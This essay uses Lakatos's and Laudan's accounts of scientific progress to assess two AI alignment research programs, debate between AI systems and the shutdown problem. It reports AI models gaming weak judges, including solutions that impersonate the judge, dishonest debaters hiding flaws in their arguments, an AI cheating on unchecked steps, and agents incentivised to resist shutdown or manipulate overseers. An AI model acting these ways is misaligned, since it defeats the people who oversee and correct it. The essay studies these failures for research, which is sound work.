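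Lakatos's verdict has another weakness, which is that people can disagree about which of two problems is more interesting, and checking dates won't settle it. It is easier to check whether solving the new problem would help to solve the one it came from. For MIRI's puzzle about the $5 and $10 bills, the chain of reasons might be that explaining why the agent takes the $5 would help us understand how an agent should evaluate actions it will not take. That would help us design systems that choose well, which might reliably pursue the goals people give them. A skeptic can then attack a particular link, for instance by arguing that systems trained on data will never evaluate actions by searching for proofs. A program whose members can't write down such a chain has probably drifted.

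### Problems that the program was not built to solve

Michael Hallett proposed another answer in 1979, roughly Zahar's amendment with problems in place of facts. A mathematical program makes progress if it solves problems that its members did not design it to solve.

In the sixteenth century, for example, Italian mathematicians began using complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers, to solve cubic equations. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently used functions of complex numbers to prove how quickly primes become rarer among larger numbers. Nobody had introduced complex numbers to count primes, so this success is good evidence that the concept was worth having.

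String theory had a success of this kind too. It began around 1970 as a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. According to Johansson and Matsubara, it turned out to contain something physicists could interpret as a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. After physicists found a better theory of the strong force, string theorists took up the more ambitious problem of unifying all the forces. Lakatos would presumably have called this a progressive problem-shift. But it did not produce a testable prediction, and many string theorists later gave up hope of deriving the constants of nature from the theory. So a program can do well by Hallett's criterion for a long time without anyone finding out whether it is true of the world.

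A judge can often apply the criterion from the published record alone, by checking whether somebody stated the problem before the program's definitions existed, or without knowing about them, and whether the solution relies on those definitions. The judge should also credit the right program. Martin Löb proved his theorem in 1955 to answer a question about sentences that assert their own provability, so when the theorem explains why MIRI's agent takes the $5, this is a success for the logic of provability. MIRI's agenda would earn the same kind of credit if, for example, an economist used one of its definitions to settle a question in economics.

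The criterion has a limit for a funder, because a definition of agency might solve a famous problem in game theory without making AI systems any safer. Solving that problem would suggest that the definition is a natural one, but for alignment, solving a problem from another AI safety group would count for more.

### Testing the bridge to a real system

To get a prediction from a theorem, researchers have to add the claim that some real system meets the theorem's conditions closely enough. That claim can be false even though the theorem is proven.

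Suppose an AI system carries out a long task and a supervisor checks each step with probability 5%. If the system cheats on 60 steps, the probability that the supervisor checks none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. This is a very simple theorem. To apply it, researchers might assume that the supervisor recognizes cheating whenever they look at it and that the system can't tell which steps the supervisor will check.

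Now suppose they run the experiment and the supervisor misses all the cheating in half of the runs. The arithmetic is correct, so the bridge must have failed. One researcher suggests that the supervisor recognizes only 23% of the cheating they look at, since (1 − 0.05 × 0.23)⁶⁰ is about a half. Another gets an equally good fit by suggesting that in 48% of the runs the system works out which steps the supervisor will check and cheats elsewhere.

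The failed experiment supports neither repair, because each researcher picked a number to fit its result. But they disagree about what would happen if the supervisor checked 20% of the steps. The first researcher's repair implies that the supervisor should miss everything in about 6% of runs, while the second's implies that the figure should stay at about 48%. If the result is close to 6%, the first researcher has predicted a new fact in Lakatos's original, strict sense, because the rival view ruled it out.

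Researchers can already run experiments like this on some formal programs, including debate. As with other experiments on current systems, the results may not carry over to more capable ones, and we can't use the theorem to determine when its link to real systems will fail.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is reasonable to demand predictions at all. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was defending an idea about what he called consequentialism. He argued, roughly, that a system must forecast outcomes and search for ways around obstacles to make plans with very large effects on the world, and that such systems are dangerous by default. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked what impressive predictions the idea had made in advance.

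Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newtonian gravity as the same kind of thing. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the existence of Neptune. People asked for an equivalent from probability theory might mention the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, but that is mathematics and not a discovery about the world. Yudkowsky thought the right question about such an abstraction is how we know that some real thing is close to it.

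Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he thought was too poorly defined to make reliable predictions outside special cases. The best evidence would have been a full explanation of consequentialism, but that was hard to give. As a fallback he asked for advance predictions, as one might ask somebody to bet on a claim, to distinguish a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. He agreed that nobody needs to ask for advance predictions when physicists apply calculus to planets, because it is so clear how to do so.

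I think Yudkowsky is right in the case of theorems. The lack of a new prediction, such as the existence of a planet, is no objection to a proof. A formal program also partly answers Ngo, because its definitions are published and anyone can check what follows from them. This is an advantage over the idea the two were arguing about.

But Ngo's worry returns when somebody applies a theorem to a real system, because the word "agent" can have an exact meaning in the theorem and a loose one when the theorem is applied to a language model. Answering Yudkowsky's own question, how we know that a real thing is close to the abstraction, requires evidence. Casinos rely on probability theory, and they can calculate how often a fair roulette wheel should make them lose. If they lose much more often, they inspect the wheel. An advance prediction is a good way to find out whether the wheel is fair, even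 though it doesn't test the mathematics.

The disagreement is hardest to resolve for systems that nobody can safely build and test. In that case a judge can still ask for predictions about weaker systems, but should be less confident in the verdict.

### A checklist for judging a formal program

A judge can work through these questions for each major change in a program, and should write down a dated source for every answer.

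1. What changed, and which counterexample or failure prompted it?
2. Does the new version keep the old results that still stand, or does it just exclude the awkward case?
3. What follows from the new version that did not follow from the old one, apart from more examples of the same kind?
4. Which examples did the researchers use to motivate the new definition? These can't also support it.
5. Did a rival program already have the result, or have good reason to expect it?
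6. Would solving the current problems help to solve the original one? Write out the links.
7. Has anybody used the definitions to solve a problem from outside the program?
8. What would have to be true of a real system for the theorems to apply to it, and what result would show that it isn't?
9. Has anybody run that test, and did they publish the prediction first?

A program is theoretically progressive if changes to it keep producing new kinds of results. It is empirically progressive only if some of its predictions about real systems have also come true. Solving problems from outside the program is evidence for its definitions but can't replace those tests. If the program has made clear predictions that nobody has tested, the verdict should be "untested". A program is degenerating when researchers keep excluding counterexamples without learning anything else, when their predictions keep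 failing, or when nobody can explain how the current problems bear on the original one. How long to wait before acting on such a verdict is a separate question, and Paul Feyerabend thought Lakatos had no answer to it.

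## Lakatos's test tried on debate between AI systems

Lakatos's test is convenient to try on debate because the program's history has clear dates. Researchers proposed debate in 2018, found a serious failure in 2020 and published repairs in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Over the same years, other researchers ran debate experiments with people and language models, so a reader can assess theoretical and empirical progress separately.

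### The first version

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed the problem of training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. In their zero-sum game, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of a system play each other repeatedly, as AlphaZero did to learn Go.

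Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to compare what a judge can do with and without debaters. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

- A judge working alone can answer only the questions it can work out quickly. This class of problems is P.
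- A judge with one adviser can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them, as with a very large sudoku. This class is NP.
- A judge watching two opponents can answer any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. This class is PSPACE.

Their example of counting primes shows why the second debater helps so much. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't want to test them all. Alice has to split her total, and says 15 of the primes are below 50 and 11 are above. The 15 is right, so Bob challenges the 11. Alice splits it into 6 between 50 and 74 and 5 between 75 and 99, and Bob challenges the 5. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps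 that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13. Thirty splits are enough for a billion numbers.

The best candidate for the hard core is the 2018 paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The theory also assumes that people can judge small enough questions reliably, and every later version keeps some form of this assumption. The protective belt contains the exact rules, the debaters' computing power and the class of problems that debate is supposed to solve. The main rival is to train a single system on a judge's ratings of its answers. Experimenters often represent this rival with "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer and nobody argues back.

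Irving and colleagues said that whether their central claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their experiment, a judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results are encouraging, but pixels can't mislead a judge in the way sentences can.

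### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, or made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano dealt with the ambiguity by cross-examination, in which the opponent would question a copy of an AI debater saved at the moment it made a statement. The copy could not know what had been said since.

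This change stopped a trick and also extended the 2018 theorem to NEXP, a larger class of problems in which the argument for an answer can be exponentially long. The extension is theoretical progress by Lakatos's test.

They had no fix for a different failure, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the error.

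Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these statements must be false, since a number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater can't tell which, because being able to choose the right range every time would be a way of finding the factor. So the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and they almost certainly end at a small range with no factor in it. The judge checks that range, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater.

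The honest debater could present the fast test instead, with a proof that it works. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains a hard-to-find error. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could probably see how different the two arguments are. They were more worried about physics, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying and saw no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

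When Alice and Bob argued about primes below 100, Bob always knew which half was wrong. The 2018 theorem guarantees this only by assuming he has unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. They did mention that random checks could still handle short arguments, as well as arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws, a kind that became important later.

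The failure also changed what the hard core could mean. The hard core was in serious trouble as a claim about the 2018 rules and realistic debaters, so the later papers look for rules under which it is true. A single counterexample can't refute the claim that such rules exist. A skeptic should therefore ask what each new set of rules can and can't do.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. Roughly, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps a person could check, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win with not much more work than it takes to solve the problem being debated, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

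Besides repairing the failure, they proved that the number of human judgments can stay constant however long the argument gets. A person checking a contract written by an AI system would read the same number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The guarantee also covers judgments that vary at random, whereas the 2018 method for checking a long simulation worked only if nothing in the simulation was random. They checked the theorem for randomly varying judgments in Lean, a proof-checking language.

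But the repair gives up much of what made debate attractive. Debaters were supposed to explore a small part of an enormous argument, and now one of them has to write it all down. A later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while a version people could check is far too long to produce. Researchers then have to split the argument into parts again, which brings back the obfuscation.

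In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that a judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with *s* elementary steps, which is about 23 bits for a million steps. They also proved that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The result is new and surprising, but it assumes all-powerful debaters. It therefore improves the 2018 version without addressing the failure of 2020.

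### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to splitting but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

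Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. To win much, Alice would have to pick a subclaim whose probability he has badly misjudged, and she can't find one, so a liar no longer gains by making the flaw hard to find.

The theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of levels of splitting, and let *ρ* measure how fragile the argument is.

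- **Completeness.** An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice there is a Bob, using only moderately more computation, who keeps her average reward to at most *p*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*. Here *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly and *η* is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

If Alice's average reward is close to 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) and *η* is small enough, *p* must be close to 1, so developers could tell from her reward whether the training had worked.

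Completeness requires that Alice can answer every subquestion that comes up and that her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favor, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most found it works, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of 99 steps to be right, *ρ* is 99.

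The scheme's soundness doesn't depend on stability. Although the scheme will reject some true but unstable arguments, a liar can't win on average by using an unstable one. Neither earlier version had this property for arguments too long to write out.

"Moderately more computation" is a generous description, however. With three levels of splitting, each with three true subclaims decided by majority vote, *ρ* is 1.5. For a guarantee that Alice is right at least 95% of the time, the formula then allows Bob a circuit of about 3.5 billion gates per bit of the question, times a constant that the theorem leaves open. This is an upper limit, and a trained network might make good enough estimates with much less computation.

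The first version of the main theorem was also wrong. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Three other researchers found the error, replaced the conditional probabilities with each subclaim's overall probability, and became co-authors of the corrected paper, dated July 2026. The new definition matched fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already used to study how many questions an algorithm has to ask.

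### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this match to design a simpler game for the same class of problems. After Alice divides her claim, she loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

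Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim. If most of the studies don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. With three levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, in one run of the game, and with probability at least 99% in 293 runs. The full tree, by comparison, has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints. If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 studies supported her, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob could reject her argument as too fragile.

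This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate the strategy Bob needs to beat a dishonest Alice depends on how she plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that any method using people only as a source of answers, with no knowledge of how they reach them, needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* human judgments to find a flaw. All earlier theory of debate had used people this way. New rules of the same kind can't do much better, and researchers now know which assumption they would have to change.

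The limit is severe for the example that introduced debate. Alice's total for the primes below 100 is right only if both halves are, so each split has a *ρ* of 2, and seven splits give 2⁷ = 128. Testing all the numbers would take less work. The 2018 rules still work here, but only if Bob can count primes himself.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection from outside the program in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Debate is supposed to be a way of training AI systems, but most of the theory is about systems that already know what the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which competing debaters can't learn the right answers but cooperating ones can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found cases in which *k* wrong verdicts from the judge cause many times *k* wrong answers. In ordinary learning of this kind,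 the share of wrong answers eventually falls to about the share of wrong verdicts.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that competition usually hurts. But they mean that a theorem about who wins the game is not yet a reason to use the game for training.

### What the experiments tested

Most experimenters have used short debates in ordinary language, with no calculated odds or probabilities for subclaims, so they were testing something close to the 2018 version.

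Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if lies are harder to defend than the truth. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

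Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that might explain the mixed results. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One system proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed. For three pairs, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For the other two pairs there was no clear difference. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. With only five pairs tested, Elasky and colleagues describe this explanation as a hypothesis.

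Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the results. In the theory, debate is powerful because a long exchange narrows a dispute down to something the judge can check. Here, a single critique seems to account for nearly all of the effect.

The program's most distinctive prediction is that, if lies are harder to defend than the truth, training debaters to win should lead a judge to better answers. Training a lone adviser, or consultant, to win may only make it more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found this pattern in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not improve it.

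Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a stronger test at Google DeepMind. They trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. When the first model worked alone, its reward rose while its accuracy fell, because it learned to fool the judge. For example, by late in training almost all of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge.

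When they trained the model to play a critic as well, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, but it did with an even weaker one. That result fits the theory better than Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals.

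The same experiments also count against the hard core. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to persuade the judge.

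*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a series of experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. If developers use AI judges for most training because human time is expensive, these mixed results may matter more than the improvement in people.

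Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. However, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the tricks. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that people judge reliably, but weaker evidence about whether an opponent can refute a lie.

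None of these experiments tests the theorems from 2023 or later. But in 2026 researchers trained language models under the prover-estimator rules and found that the theory's assumptions about how well the debaters learn to respond to each other did not hold. The theorem is still valid, but it did not apply to these models.

### The verdict

The table lists what each repair added and what it cost.

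| Repair | Result that the earlier versions did not imply | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination, 2020 | Unlimited debaters can settle a larger class of problems | It does not help with obfuscated arguments |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | A constant number of human judgments is enough, even if they vary at random | Somebody has to write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | A liar loses on average even if nobody can find the flaw | Honest debaters need stable arguments |
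| Random checking, 2026 | The guarantee holds for each question, and similar methods can't do much better | Honest debaters still need stable arguments |

Debate is theoretically progressive because each repair had consequences beyond removing the failure that prompted it. Even correcting the faulty theorem led to a simpler game and a proof of its limits.

The debate program has made real but small empirical progress, all of it in the oldest version. In 2018 Irving and colleagues hoped that training debaters against each other would make them honest. Since then, two teams have found that this training keeps a judge more accurate than training a lone adviser does. That is enough to make the whole program progressive by Lakatos's definition. Judging the versions separately is more informative, because the first has some support while the new predictions of the later ones have none so far. Any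 critic might make a judge harder to fool, though, in which case the comparison with complexity classes isn't needed to explain the two teams' result.

The best case against the favorable theoretical verdict starts from the failure report. Barnes and Christiano said in 2020 that random checks could handle arguments that can't be wrong unless they contain many flaws. The 2026 game consists of random checks on such arguments. A critic could say that the researchers excluded the counterexamples, spent six years describing the remaining cases, and drifted from supervising very capable systems to measuring the sensitivity of mathematical functions. Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this robust.

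The critic is right that the idea was not new. But in 2020 nobody had a measure of how robust an argument must be, a way to stop liars from winning with fragile arguments, or a proof that similar methods could do no better. These results explain why some arguments can safely be checked this way, much as counting tunnels explains why Euler's formula fails for a picture frame. They also bear directly on the original problem, because a developer can use them to decide which arguments to demand from an AI system. The label "theoretically progressive" therefore still applies.

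The complaint about important decisions is harder to answer, because nobody has measured how often AI systems can support their real work, such as a large program or a research report, with stable arguments. Experimenters could ask systems to break such work into subclaims, then calculate *ρ*, plant errors and count how often the random checks find them. The theory predicts that the checks will find a planted error at least once in every *ρ*^*d* runs on average. A much lower rate would suggest that the human judgments at the end are not reliable enough. If most real arguments are too fragile to use, the critic will have been right about the drift, even though the theorems will still be correct.

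## Laudan's balance of problems, tried on the shutdown problem

Work on the shutdown problem is even harder to judge by its predictions than work on debate. Much of it consists of finding an unwanted consequence of a proposed agent design and then looking for a better design. Laudan's measure should suit this work better.

### How the measure works

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan described two kinds of problem. An empirical problem is a state of affairs that people believe to be real and think needs explaining. A theory solves it if a description of that state of affairs follows from the theory and the starting conditions, whether or not the theory is true. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Failing to solve an empirical problem counts against a theory only when a rival has solved it, in which case Laudan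 called the problem an anomaly.

A conceptual problem is a problem with the theory itself. Koertge's *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1981) summarizes Laudan's two types. A theory has an internal problem if it is vague, circular or contradictory, and an external problem if it clashes with something people have good reason to accept, such as a well-tested theory, a view about scientific method or an ethical doctrine. Laudan thought conceptual problems had mattered at least as much as empirical ones in the history of science.

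The judge gives each problem a weight for its importance and then calculates

effectiveness = solved problems − anomalies − conceptual problems.

Progress is a rise in this number. Suppose a theory has solved three problems of weight 2, and has one anomaly of weight 2 and one contradiction of weight 3. Its effectiveness is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. If somebody removes the contradiction without explaining anything new, its effectiveness rises to 4. Popper would not have called this progress, because he thought science advances only when its theories make larger claims about the world. Laudan (1981) insisted on this difference between his view and Popper's in *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to Koertge and other critics.

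This is why the measure suits theory that predicts little. Laudan also denied that science has methods of its own, and thought that philosophers and historians assess ideas in much the same way as scientists do. It is therefore reasonable to apply his measure to formal theory, with one adaptation. His empirical problems are facts to explain, whereas a designer has requirements to meet, so the closest equivalent is that a proposal solves a requirement if its definitions imply that the agent meets it.

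### The list of problems

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator. A clever enough system could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested making the system indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wrote down what a solution would have to achieve. They considered agents that maximize expected utility, meaning that the agent's goal assigns a number to each outcome and the agent picks the action with the highest average. They listed five requirements for such a goal:

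1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

Soares and his colleagues used the shutdown button as a small model of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. They didn't expect anyone to attach literal buttons to AI systems. They also rejected the obvious solution of penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, because it would still have a reason to search for tricks that the penalties didn't cover.

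The list makes a good set of problems for Laudan's measure because it has a date and was written by people who had no solution of their own to favor. They said they knew of no design that met all five.

### Utility indifference

The simplest design gives the agent its normal goal while the button is unpressed and a fixed reward for shutting down once it is pressed. The reward is hard to choose. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 units to the agent and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of its normal goal to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

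- With a shutdown reward of 7, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. Preventing the pressing is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the agent interferes.
- With a reward of 11, leaving the button alone is worth 10.5. Causing the pressing is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.8, so the agent tries to get itself switched off.

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues proved that a reward can always be too low or too high in this way. An agent that wants to be switched off might do something terrible to make people press the button.

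Utility indifference, which developed from Armstrong's idea, adjusts the reward automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown reward plus a correction that makes the total equal, on average, to the reward it would have expected if the button had not been pressed. It therefore gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when the button is pressed, because the correction depends only on what it did before the press.

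Soares and colleagues found two faults. One is that the agent can violate the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop when somebody presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do that work, because the correction makes up for whatever goes wrong after a shutdown.

They called the other fault "managing the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 either way, so it builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates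 the second.

Soares and colleagues thought a different account of how the agent reasons about its actions might fix the second fault. The first looked harder to fix because it comes from the correction itself.

### Why ordinary preferences cause trouble

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty is not limited to one kind of goal. Thorstad (2026) sets out the argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences don't run in circles, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not the tampering itself.

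An agent will therefore reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. It is safe only if the two prospects are exactly tied. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this to a knife edge, because making either prospect slightly better breaks the tie.

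But a lack of preference can persist even when one option improves slightly. In Thornley's example, a customer sometimes picks pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio. Adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't change this, even though the customer always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Such preferences are incomplete. No one can represent them by giving each flavor a number, since pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, whose numbers must differ.

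Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life runs from the agent's start to its shutdown. He defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

That raises the worry that the agent will choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley answers that in the real world, either choice only changes the odds of the agent running for a longer or shorter time. He then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between, just as a customer who is happy with any flavor on a prize wheel doesn't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the spin.

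His worked example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down:

| The agent's choice | If it stops early | If it runs longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip at either length, so it always allows shutdown. The example deliberately gives the agent a bad goal, because Thornley intends the design as a backstop in case people fail to give the agent good ones.

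The theorem applies only if allowing shutdown is at least as good for the agent as resisting it, for every length of time the agent might run, and better for at least one. The coin example from 2015 seems not to meet this condition. Building the arm is better for the agent if it runs for a long time (10 instead of 5) and worse if it stops early (0 instead of 5), so the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent would build it.

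Some philosophers object that people can lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think that sticking to the plan is irrational too, but he points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible for an agent to behave this way.

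*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a rival design, raises a more practical objection. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is, so it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the agent has a one in a thousand chance of not being switched off tonight. One plan earns 5 either way. Another earns 1 if the agent is switched off and 10 if it isn't. Because the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it compares 5 + 5 with 1 + 10 and picks the second plan.

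### Tests in trained agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried the training method on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used more capable agents and tested them on 200 grids they had not seen in training. Each grid contained a button that delayed shutdown. During training, an agent faced the same grid 32 times with no memory of earlier attempts, and its reward shrank if it kept choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The best policy is to choose that length at random and then collect as much as possible in that time.

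The agents mostly learned this. They scored about 0.75 out of 1 for randomness, compared with 0 for agents trained in the ordinary way. They also collected 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, while the ordinary agents collected 64% to 67%. A small language model, given 1,000 similar choices in words, took the longer option 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, and always picked the best coin for the length it chose.

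The second score is more lenient than it looks. If an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time or one worth 4 by pressing the delay button, the ordinary agent gets 4 and an agent that chooses at random averages 3. Both get full marks, because the score compares each result only with the best possible one for that length. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. If the distant coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the random one would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness and plan to test whether agents that satisfy Thornley's full theory would do better.

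The language model also had 100 chances to influence a human overseer. Doing so would raise its average reward but lower its reward for a given length, much like resisting in the paperclip example. The ordinary model took the chance 91% of the time and the specially trained one 47%, an improvement, but the theory implies 0%. A model that had only learned to choose at random between long and short would take it about 50% of the time, which is the failure that Thornley argued competent agents would avoid.

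The LessWrong post *Towards shutdownable agents*, from the same team, reports newer and more encouraging figures. With training, the average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. A coin toss explains these results less well than the earlier ones, but the models still resist far more often than the theory allows.

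### Rival proposals

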